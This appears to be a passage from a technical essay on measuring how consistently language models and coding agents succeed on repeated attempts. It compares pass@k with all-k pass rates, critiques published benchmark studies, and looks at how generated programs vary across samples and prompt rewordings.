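Measuring consistent success requires the whole pass@k curve, as two more invented models illustrate. Model C always solves a third of the problems and solves each of the others 25% of the time. Model D never solves a third of the problems and solves each of the others 75% of the time.

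| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@5 | All-5 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 62.5% | 84.2% | 33.4% |
| Model D | 50% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 15.8% |

When two models have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 always has the lower all-2 rate. At larger k this is only a tendency. Model C, for example, has both a higher pass@5 and a higher all-5 rate than model D. Someone comparing only pass@1 and pass@5 could mistake D for the more consistent model because its curve flattens sooner.

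The alternating sum is a poor way to compute the all-k rate from published scores, because it subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. For k = 5, it multiplies the five scores by 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. If each score has an independent error of one percentage point, the result has an error of about 16 points. For k = 10, the largest multiplier is 252, and rounding the scores to one decimal place causes a typical error of 12 points and a worst-case error of 51.

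Singh and Singh had the same kind of numerical problem in a related calculation of the range of pass@1,000 scores compatible with smaller samples. With 32 samples per problem, 16-digit arithmetic failed on all four of their data sets. With 64 samples, even 50 digits were too few for two of the four.

An evaluator who has the pass counts can skip the subtractions and compute $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ directly. Both methods give the same answer when the scores are unrounded and come from the same samples.

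Neither method works for k greater than n, for the same reason that n samples per problem can't determine pass@k beyond n. Evaluators can only bound the chance that a longer run of attempts will all pass. If the chance that five attempts all pass is 50%, the chance that 20 all pass is between 6% and 50%. It is 6% if every problem has the same p, and 50% if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

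### How many passes in a row are enough?

Five passes out of five look like reliability, but they prove little about a single problem. If p were 0.55, five attempts would still all pass 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the results rule out only lower values. In general, n passes without a failure rule out values of p below $0.05^{1/n}$:

| Passes without a failure | Lowest p still plausible | Chance of ten more passes at that p |
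|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 74% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 90% |

Showing that p is above 0.99 takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 with one failure. Showing that it is above 0.999 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Few evaluators will pay for that many runs of a long agent task that costs several dollars per attempt.

Estimating the average over a benchmark takes far fewer runs per problem, since errors on different problems partly cancel. Five runs on each of several hundred problems can give a decent estimate of the all-5 pass rate, but they don't show which problems the model has mastered. On 100 problems with p = 0.8, a model would pass all five runs on about 33, and an evaluator might label those 33 stable. Which problems get that label is mostly luck. In five more runs on all 100 problems, the model would again pass every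 time on about 33, but only about 11 of those would be from the first group.

The all-5 rate is also a poor guide to reliability over many more runs. An agent with p = 0.98 on a task passes five times in a row 90% of the time but gets through 100 repetitions without a failure only 13% of the time.

### When attempts aren't independent

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Suppose an agent's success probability on a task is 0.9 when the server is quiet and 0.5 when it is busy, and that each condition holds half the time. Five attempts at unrelated times have a 16.8% chance of all passing. Five attempts in quick succession, under the same condition, have a 31.1% chance. Pass@5, by contrast, falls from 99.8% to 98.4% when the attempts share a condition. Running an evaluation in one sitting can therefore make an agent look more consistent than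 its users will find it over a month.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a hidden condition shared by all k attempts can only raise the all-k pass rate above (pass@1)^k, the value for independent attempts, and proposes using the gap as a warning sign. Evaluators have to compare the two for one problem at a time, because across a benchmark the all-k rate exceeds (pass@1)^k whenever problems differ in difficulty, as it does for model A, even if every attempt is independent. They also have to repeat the problem in several separate sessions, because attempts in a single batch all share the same condition, and check whether the pass rate varies more between sessions than chance would explain.

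Attempts can also affect one another directly. If an agent refunds an order and the evaluator doesn't reset the database, the next attempt starts with an order that is already refunded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore restricts both estimators to attempts that leave nothing changed for later ones. A server that stores and reuses earlier responses causes a similar problem, since five copies of one passing program are a single success. With fully deterministic greedy decoding, the all-k pass rate and pass@k both equal pass@1 for every k, but a slightly reworded prompt could still change the result.

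Identities between points on the curve also hold only if every point comes from the same model and settings. A best-temperature curve, like the one for Codex, mixes temperatures, so putting its scores into the alternating sum can give an all-k rate that no single setting would produce, or even a negative rate.

Faulty tests distort the all-k rate too, and flaky tests distort it more than they distort pass@k. If a model always writes a correct program, but the tests reject it at random 20% of the time, pass@10 is still almost 100%, while the all-10 pass rate is only 11%. Weak tests inflate the all-k rate. A model that writes the same wrong program every time can have an all-k rate of 100% if no test exposes the mistake.

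## How consistent are models when the same task is repeated?

On short programming problems, the share a model solves five times out of five is typically 2 to 18 percentage points below its average success rate. On long agent tasks, the gap is often much larger, and two models with nearly the same average can differ widely in how often they repeat a success.

### Sixteen models on a hundred new problems

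The most detailed results for single programs come from Zhou and colleagues. They used the 100 newest free problems on the programming practice site LeetCode to reduce the chance that models had trained on the solutions. In March and April 2026, they had 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Qwen and DeepSeek write five Python programs per problem with each of two prompts. One prompt gave detailed advice about constraints and unusual inputs, and the other was shorter. The temperature was 0.3 for nearly every model. They graded all 16,000 programs with LeetCode's tests.

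Their "run-level pass rate" is pass@1, and their "perfect stability rate" is the all-5 pass rate, estimated from exactly five samples. Their "average variance" is the gain from pass@1 to pass@2, apart from the missing correction factor. These are six of the models with the detailed prompt:

| Model | Pass@1 | All-5 pass rate | Gap (points) | Problems with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75% | 11.2 | 17–20 |
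| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2% | 74% | 10.2 | 17–23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.2% | 53% | 16.2 | 25–33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36% | 17.8 | 30–44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43% | 9.8 | 16–20 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32% | 2.4 | 4–5 |

The last column counts the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others. Zhou and colleagues don't report these counts, but with five attempts per problem, only a few combinations of results fit the three figures they published. Qwen-Turbo, the weakest model in the table, was also the most consistent. It solved 32 problems every time, failed 63 or 64 every time, and had mixed results on only four or five. Gemini 2.5 Flash had mixed results on at least 30.

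### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

Zhou and colleagues stress that the gap between average success and success on all five attempts is largest for models in the middle of the range. They acknowledge that this pattern is partly built into the measures. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the gap is $p-p^5$, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 53 points when p = 0.67. For a benchmark with a given pass@1, the gap is largest when every problem has the same p. The largest possible gap is therefore 49 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 for Qwen-Turbo.

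The observed gaps are far below these limits because, on most problems, a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The limits also vary much less than the gaps do, so they can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash lost seven times as many points as Qwen-Turbo. Zhou and colleagues argue that mid-scoring models have success probabilities clustered in the middle, but a model can average near 50% without this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same average as Gemini 2.5 Flash but gave inconsistent results on about half as many problems.

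Nor is the middle quite where the gap peaks. Grouping all 32 combinations of model and prompt by pass@1 gives these averages:

| Pass@1 | Combinations | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 4 | 3.8 |
| 40–65% | 15 | 10.7 |
| 65–80% | 5 | 15.1 |
| Above 80% | 8 | 12.2 |

A model with a high average can still have a large gap, unless the average is close to 100%. The highest group has a larger average gap than the middle one. With the shorter prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini had a pass@1 of 85.6% and a gap of 16.6 points, the third largest in the study.

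### Which of the other findings hold up?

Zhou and colleagues also report that the two measures can rank models differently. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini on pass@1 (59.6% to 58.4%) but lost on the all-5 rate (47.5% to 50%). Such reversals are possible, but this one is too small to prove much, because the gap in the all-5 rate is only about three problems. Even if the models differed on only those three, the same model would win all three by chance a quarter of the time. With the shorter prompt, the models tied on pass@1 and GPT-4.1 had the higher all-5 rate.

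The all-5 rate of 47.5% is also impossible with 100 problems, because it has to correspond to a whole number of problems solved. All three published figures for GPT-4.1 with this prompt fit a total of 99 problems, with 47 solved in all five runs. One problem was probably left out of the count. That hardly changes the result, but it matters for a comparison that depends on three problems.

The temperature of o4-mini is unknown because OpenAI doesn't let users set it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may have looked stable only because its outputs barely varied, though its large gap with the shorter prompt suggests that they did vary. The unknown setting still makes it unfair to compare o4-mini's consistency with that of models sampled at a temperature of 0.3.

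Zhou and colleagues found no sign that reasoning models are more consistent than other models with similar accuracy. They fitted a straight line that predicts the gap from pass@1, then checked whether the four reasoning models fell below it. On average, the reasoning models were 0.04 points below the line and the others were 0.01 above it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 97% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was about 4.4 points below the line, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on was 3.0 above it. As the researchers note, four models are too few to rule out a real effect. A straight line also fits poorly because the gap rises and then falls as pass@1 increases. DeepSeek-R1's gap was only about 3 points smaller than that of the other models with pass@1 above 80%.

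In the one direct comparison of a model with and without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash's all-5 rate with the detailed prompt was 58% with thinking and 36% without. But the thinking version could write up to 24,576 tokens and the other only 4,096, so the higher limit may account for some of the improvement.

The choice of prompt made no clear difference either. The all-5 rate changed by at most 6 points between prompts, and none of the 16 changes was statistically significant. With only 100 problems, a real change of 4 points would usually be missed.

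### From programs to agents

When Yao and colleagues introduced the all-k rate for agents in 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of their shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success on each attempt, the all-8 rate would have been only 2%, so there must have been some tasks the agent nearly always completed. The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at 1.0, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording.

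Scores on these tasks have risen a great deal, partly because faulty tasks have been removed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and uses only the other 26. Princeton's online results table, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists agents with average success rates of 80.8% and 83.1% on those 26 tasks. GPT-4o scored 35% on the original 50.

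Later versions of the benchmark are harder. A banking version leaves the bank's policies out of the agent's instructions, so the agent has to search documents for them. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), published results from leading models were around 25% on a single attempt, and the best models reached only about 40% even when their instructions included the documents each task required. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds simulated customers who express emotions, and even the strongest agents complete only about a third of its tasks on all three attempts.

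Coding agents show similar losses. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, gave agents 284 tasks in real software projects, which involved answering questions about the code, writing tests or reorganising code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times:

| Model | Agent program | Pass@1 | All-3 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
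| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 38.9% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

Opus 4.6 was only 3.3 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on average, but it completed about 65 tasks on all three attempts, compared with about 41 for Sonnet. This gap is much better evidence of a difference in repeated success than the three-problem gap between the GPT-4.1 models. The agent program also matters. Running GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own program, instead of the much simpler mini-SWE-agent raised its pass@1 by 5.5 points but its all-3 rate by only 0.3, so nearly all the added successes were on tasks it didn't complete on all three attempts.

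Some of the inconsistency in these figures comes from the grading. A language model checks each result against a list of requirements, and a single failed requirement can fail the whole task. In a test where the grader graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 99.2% of the requirements. With ten or more requirements per task, even rare changes of verdict will lower the all-3 rate slightly.

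A steady total score can hide a lot of variation on individual tasks. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that fixes software bugs and calls it stable because its total score had a standard deviation of only 2 points over five runs on 50 issues. The agent averaged 54% and had a pass@5 of 70%, which means it fixed at least ten issues in only some of the runs and at most 25 issues every time. An agent can also be steady because it keeps failing. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to the quality of working code, an agent based on GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 for overall improvement in all five runs.

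### Eight attempts with current models

The most informative recent results come from banking work, not programming. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and paying suppliers. In half the tasks the agent worked from one set of instructions, and in the other half a simulated colleague supplied information and changed the instructions along the way. Each row covers 25 tasks:

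| Tasks | Model | Pass@1 | Never passed | Mixed | Passed all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| One instruction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| One instruction | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| One instruction | Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| With a colleague | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| With a colleague | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 |
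| With a colleague | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| With a colleague | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 |

On the tasks with one instruction, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were 3.5 points apart on average, yet Opus passed six tasks all eight times and Gemini passed none all eight times. If neither model had an advantage, all six would go to the same model about 3% of the time. This is the most striking of several possible comparisons, so it deserves some caution. Still, the two models closely resemble the invented models A and B from the previous section. Grok and Sol are a similar pair on the tasks with a colleague. Grok passed 22 tasks at least once but none every time, while Sol passed only 14 at least once but five every time.

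A model's consistency also depends on the kind of task. Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher average on the tasks with a colleague than on the others, but it passed only two of the colleague tasks every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead than on those where it should stop, and the opposite was true of Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.3-Flash also failed all three attempts at each of the 18 tasks where the right decision was to change course.

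Rankings can also change with the measure. On CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher pass@1 than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% to 67%), but Opus has a higher all-3 rate (58% to 53%).

### Do stronger models become more consistent?

The clearest evidence that they do comes from a study of diagnosis, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). Agents received the records of 90 failures in large online services and had to name the component that caused each failure, not write a program to fix it. The study compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, with three attempts per case in each of two agent programs.

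Average success was 16 to 18 points higher with Sol than with Luna, but the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved on some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so most of the improvement came from cases that Luna could already solve some of the time. Bi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model mainly improves reliability. This evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, though the pattern was the same in both agent programs.

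Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on the 26 clean airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for general assistants. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

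There is a simpler explanation in the way they measure consistency. They score each task as

$$(2p-1)^2=1-4p(1-p)$$

and average over the tasks. They describe the result as independent of accuracy, but it isn't. A model with p = 0.02 on every task scores 0.92, a model with p = 0.9 scores 0.64, and a model that always fails gets a perfect 1. A small model can therefore look consistent because it reliably fails, and Rabanser and colleagues offer the same explanation for some models' higher consistency on the hardest GAIA tasks. Using the observed pass rate in place of p also makes the scores too high. With five runs, a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

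*SEATauBench* divides the all-k pass rate by pass@1, which is a fairer way to compare strong and weak models because repeated failure doesn't raise the score. In the LeetCode results, this ratio was 81–89% for the eight combinations with a pass@1 above 80% and 82–93% for the four below 40%, so stronger models were no better at repeating their successes than the weakest ones. The lowest ratios, 67% and 68%, were both for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with pass@1 between 40% and 80%.

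These results are compatible if capability mostly changes which problems a model solves only some of the time. As a model improves, it begins to solve those problems every time, and to sometimes solve some problems it never solved before. A fixed benchmark eventually runs out of harder problems, so the model looks increasingly consistent. On a harder benchmark, its results are mixed again. In *Bank-World*, 126 of the 200 model-task pairs had mixed results over eight attempts, even though the models were among the strongest available in October 2026.

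Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately even for very capable models, because capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, and researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. The results for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon support this argument, since the two models have similar averages but different all-8 rates.

### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

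A model could become more consistent in a stronger sense, by wavering over a narrower range of difficulty. The invented success rates below show the difference. Difficulty is the time that a human expert needs for the task:

| Expert time | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Stronger, equally wide range | ~100% | 99% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
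| Stronger, narrower range | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | 94% | 50% | 6% |

On a benchmark of tasks that take one to four hours, two attempts at the same task disagree 31% of the time for the weaker model, and 5% and 0.3% of the time for the two stronger models. Both stronger models appear far more consistent, but the one at 5% has only shifted the range where its results vary to longer tasks. The comparison by Bi and colleagues can't distinguish greater consistency from such a shift, because both models it compared worked on the same 90 failures.

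The remedy is to test each model on tasks centred on its own 50% point. On tasks of two to eight hours, two attempts by the weaker model disagree 38% of the time. On tasks of eight to 32 hours, two attempts by the first stronger model also disagree 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the second. At matched difficulty, then, only the second stronger model is more consistent than the weaker one.

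The researchers would have to choose the tasks by something other than the models' results, such as expert time. If they picked tasks because a model had passed five of ten attempts, some would be there by luck, and new attempts would show success rates further from one half. They would also need enough attempts, perhaps 20 or 30 per task, to compare the results task by task, because an average success rate of 50% on tasks that take experts 16 hours could mean that the model solves each task about half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The paired statistical tests that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies to repeated attempts would suit this comparison. They can detect tasks that became more or less reliable after a change, even when the overall all-k rate stays the same.

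Both models should run in the same agent program, with the same time and token limits and with tests that return the same result each time they run on the same code. Temperature is harder to match, because some companies fix it for their reasoning models. If the newer model samples at a lower temperature, its attempts may agree more often for that reason alone.

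## Do programs that pass the same tests behave alike?

A model whose all-k pass rate on a problem is 100% may write a different program on every attempt. *Dynamic Stability of LLM-Generated Code* (Rajput, Bonkoungou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of customer records. One program goes through the list once and stores each new record in a hash set, a data structure that takes about the same time to look up a record however many it holds. Another uses nested loops to compare each record with every unique record found so far. Given the records A, B, A, C, B, D, both programs return A, B, C, D, so both pass a test on that list.

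The two programs differ in text and structure, and on longer lists they differ in speed. For a million records without duplicates, the hash-set program does a million lookups, which takes about a second. The nested loops make about 500 billion comparisons, which would take 14 hours at ten million per second. The hash-set program needs more memory, because it keeps a set as well as the list of results. It also stops with an error if a record is a Python list, since Python can't put lists in a set, while the nested loops handle such records. The slower program is a security risk if outsiders can submit the records, because one long list could tie up a server for hours.

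### Different text, different output

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, asked ChatGPT for five programs for each of 829 problems. The problems came from CodeContests, HumanEval and APPS, another collection of programming exercises. Ouyang and colleagues revised the study in 2024, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
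|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 16% | 42% | 63% |
| Problems with no test on which all five outputs matched | 75.76% | 51.00% | 47.56% |
| The same at temperature zero | 43.64% | 27.40% | 18.29% |
| Average share of matching outputs for two programs | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| Average overlap in text for two programs | 23% | 24% | 41% |
| Average overlap in structure for two programs | 56% | 63% | 70% |

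The temperature was 1 in every row except the third. Text overlap is the length of the longest sequence of words and symbols that two programs share in the same order, divided by the program's length. Structural overlap compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent their loops, conditions and other parts but ignore layout. The programs overlapped much more in structure than in text, so many of their differences were superficial.

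A single bad program is enough to put a problem in the second row. If four programs are correct and the fifth crashes on every test, there is no test on which all five match. The row therefore doesn't support Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that most problems received programs with "completely different semantics". If no two programs had ever agreed on nearly half of the HumanEval problems, the average agreement between two programs could not have been 67%.

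The measure also includes both correct and incorrect programs. When a test accepts only one output, all passing programs must return that output, so any disagreement means that at least one program failed. On 65 HumanEval problems, which make up most of the 78 in the second row, one program passed every test and another passed none. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT was often wrong in different ways, but not how much its correct programs varied.

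Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it, as one would expect from a hosted model. GPT-4 was much less sensitive to temperature. On CodeContests, the figure for the second row was 46% at temperature 1 and 41% at zero. The similarity between programs also depended on the prompt. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5's programs for CodeContests overlapped by 71% in text with a prompt for concise code, but by only 39% with a prompt for a step-by-step plan first.

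A model can consistently solve a problem without repeating the same text. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) gave GPT-4o each HumanEval prompt ten times at the default settings. All ten programs passed the tests on 75% of the problems, but the text of all ten matched on only 8.5%.

### How differently do passing programs run?

To compare only working programs, Rajput and colleagues asked 11 models for five solutions to each problem and analysed the cases in which all five passed. The problems came from CodeContests and BigO(Bench), a benchmark for algorithm efficiency. Solutions had to pass only the public tests, so some programs may still have been wrong.

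Python translates a program into simple instructions, such as loading a variable or comparing two values, before running it. The static measure counts how often each kind of instruction appears in the translated program. The run-time measure counts how often Python executes each kind on up to ten further tests. Both measures turn the counts into shares of the total, and half of each score comes from counts that give costlier instructions more weight. They then compare each pair of programs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of instruction i in the two programs, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

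$$\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1, or 100%, when the programs have no kind of instruction in common.

On BigO(Bench), divergence averaged 3–5% statically for most models and about 1% at run time. Some problems reached about 20% statically and 10–15% at run time. The programs differ more than these percentages suggest, because a divergence of 100% would require two programs with no instructions in common, which is hardly possible in real Python. If one program consists of 60% loads and 40% comparisons, and another has the opposite mix, the divergence is 2.9%. For a 56–44 split and its reverse, it is 1%.

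Even so, the averages suggest that correct solutions to the same problem usually execute a similar mix of instructions. They don't support the conclusion that the programs show "significant" instability and pose "a direct risk to production systems". The outliers are a better reason for concern, as Rajput and colleagues argue, but a high divergence doesn't show that any program is slow. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks lack the very large inputs on which an inefficient algorithm would stand out. A second version of the measures, based on variance, gives much higher percentages, but these are unreliable because one published value is 185.91%, on a scale that Rajput and colleagues prove can't exceed 100%.

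The larger problem is that shares leave out the total number of instructions. A program that executes the same mix a thousand times over has a divergence of zero from the original. In Python, the slow duplicate-removal program can check whether a record is "in" the list of unique records without a visible inner loop, while the fast program checks whether it is "in" the set. Python uses the same kind of instruction for both checks, so the measures would find the two programs very similar, though the slow one would take thousands of times longer on a long list.

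Timing the programs avoids this problem. Thureck and colleagues ran an experiment with GPT-4o that also tried four other versions of each prompt. Nearly all the programs finished the HumanEval tests within 0.16 seconds. But on one task, 24 of 40 programs took between 1.8 and 17.43 seconds, and the times for passing programs covered about the same range. Large differences in speed were rare, at least on small test inputs, but an average over the benchmark would mostly reflect that one task.

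A higher pass rate doesn't guarantee faster code. *TRACE* (2025) compared models that translate programs from one language to another. Models that produced more correct translations tended to produce slower code (a correlation of −0.54 between correctness and speed) that used memory more efficiently (0.57). *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) asked DeepSeek-Reasoner to fix software issues with code that ran faster, and some of the fixes used unusually large amounts of memory. The models in *HardSecBench* included some security protections on one attempt and left them out on another.

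Rajput and colleagues also report that, for nearly all models, a moderate increase in temperature raised pass@1 but made the passing programs less alike. They call this the "penalty of instability". A higher temperature would be expected to make programs more varied, but it does not always raise pass@1. Codex and PolyCoder had their best pass@1 at low temperatures, and Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 passed 15–16% of the CodeContests tests at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The trade-off may therefore depend on the model and the problems. Where a low temperature is best for pass@1, there is no trade-off, because it makes programs both more often correct and more alike.

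### Disagreement as a sign of error

If two programs return different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this fact to estimate how often a model makes mistakes without a reference solution. They define incoherence as the probability that two independent samples return different outputs for a randomly chosen input. The error is the probability that one sample returns a wrong output. The two are related by

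$$\text{incoherence}\le 2\times\text{error}$$

because the outputs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, and each is wrong with a probability equal to the error. An incoherence of 10% therefore means that the error is at least 5%. The reverse doesn't hold, as four invented cases for a single input show:

| Outputs from the model's programs | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% |
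| 70% correct, and the rest return the same wrong value | 30% | 42% |
| 70% correct, and the rest all return different wrong values | 30% | 51% |
| All return the same wrong value | 100% | 0% |

The 42% is the chance that one of two attempts passes and the other fails, or 2p(1 − p) with p = 0.7. In the third case, two wrong programs also behave differently from each other, which adds 9 points that a comparison of pass-or-fail results would miss. In the last case, all the programs are wrong and behave identically.

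Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP, sampling ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. They created 1,000 inputs per task by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. They ranked the models by the share of tasks with any disagreement between samples, and again by the share with any error (1 − pass@1). The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval.

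Their conclusion that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation with reference solutions goes too far. The models ranged from the small Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus, and such different models are easy to rank, so a high correlation doesn't show that the method can separate two models of similar strength. The method would also rank a model too high if it kept repeating the same mistake.

Samples often repeated the same mistake even in this experiment. Disagreement between samples revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On tasks where the samples never disagreed, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement is therefore some evidence that programs are correct, but not strong evidence.

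Agreement among sampled programs is even weaker evidence of correctness at a low temperature. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks that disagreement revealed fell from about 80% at temperature 1 to 54% at 0.2. With deterministic greedy decoding, it would be zero. Drawing more samples helps up to a point. Disagreement revealed 40% of the faulty tasks with two programs per task, 72% with ten, and 81% with fifty.

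Valentin and colleagues say that the method never produces false alarms, but this holds only if each input has exactly one correct output. If the description of the duplicate-removal task doesn't say what order the records should be in, two correct programs can return them in different orders. The disagreement then comes from the gap in the description, not from a bug. The method is useful for checking programs that have already passed their tests, because a developer can run two of them on many generated inputs and look at any input on which they differ, without working out the correct output for every input in advance.

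### The same task in other words

All the comparisons above repeat the same prompt, but two users would probably describe the same task differently. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) created 12,834 variants of the HumanEval prompts, with changes such as typos, synonyms, paraphrases, and added or removed examples. They drew ten samples per variant from each of five small models. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter coding model had a pass@1 of 68.0% on the original prompts and 60.1% on average on prompts whose descriptions GPT-4o had paraphrased.

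Picking the best of up to ten paraphrases for each problem raised its score to 78.0%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the original prompts understate what models can do, but much of the gain could be luck. Suppose a model has p = 0.7 on a problem whatever the wording. With ten samples for each of ten wordings, the best wording would show a pass rate of 90% on average. Picking the best of several misspelled function names also raised the DeepSeek model's score to 79.0%, and misspellings are unlikely to help that much. The drop to 60.1% doesn't have this problem because that score is an average over all the paraphrases.

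GPT-4o, a stronger model, lost even more in the experiment by Thureck and colleagues. Its pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 88.6% to 74.8% after a small Mistral model rewrote the problem descriptions to make them clearer. The share of problems it failed all ten times rose from 3.7% to 18.3%. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewritten descriptions, so some may have changed the task. Changing only the layout of the prompts, to JSON, Markdown or YAML, gave scores between 87.3% and 90.1%, none significantly different from the original.

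Scores can drop for several reasons. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that splitting words in HumanEval prompts made scores collapse, even though the models had often understood the task, because they copied the stray spaces into variable names and the code no longer ran. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites a study in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions cut pass@1 by 20–40%. Missing requirements are a different problem from stray spaces, because no model can reliably guess what the prompt leaves out.

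Most of these studies measure only whether the programs pass. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) compared behaviour directly on 900 Java tasks. They replaced words in each description with similar ones, starting with the smallest changes, until the model wrote a program that behaved differently from the one it had written for the original prompt. This took two to three replacements on average, and fewer on harder tasks.

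The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the four models, including Llama 2 and Gemini Pro 1.0, are old, and some of the replacements changed the meaning. One altered prompt asked for a program to "replace a specified protagonist while another character", where the original was about characters in a text. Ordinary variation between samples can also end the search. The search stopped after the models had written about 14 or 15 programs per task. If an unchanged prompt gave a program with different behaviour 7% of the time, the search would end after about 14 programs on average, even if the wording had no effect.

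Small changes to the task can also make models fail. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) uses 60 question templates, each filled in with different values to create 100 versions. In one template, the task is to sum the even numbers between two positions in a list. A programmer who can solve it for positions 1 to 8 can also solve it for 100 to 200. Yet for many templates, all five models tested solved some versions and failed others. At lower temperatures, the models more often solved every version of a template or failed every version.

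The all-k pass rate misses the effect of different wordings if every attempt uses the benchmark's own prompt. Suppose users describe a task in five equally common ways, and a model always solves it with four of them but always fails with the other. If the benchmark uses one of the four, the all-5 pass rate is 100%, even though the model will fail every time for one in five users. Choosing a wording at random for each attempt gives a success probability of 80% and an all-5 rate of 33%, which is the chance that the model succeeds for all of five different users. A single user who repeats the same wording five times has an 80% chance of five successes. To measure that, an evaluator should choose one wording at random and keep it for all five attempts.
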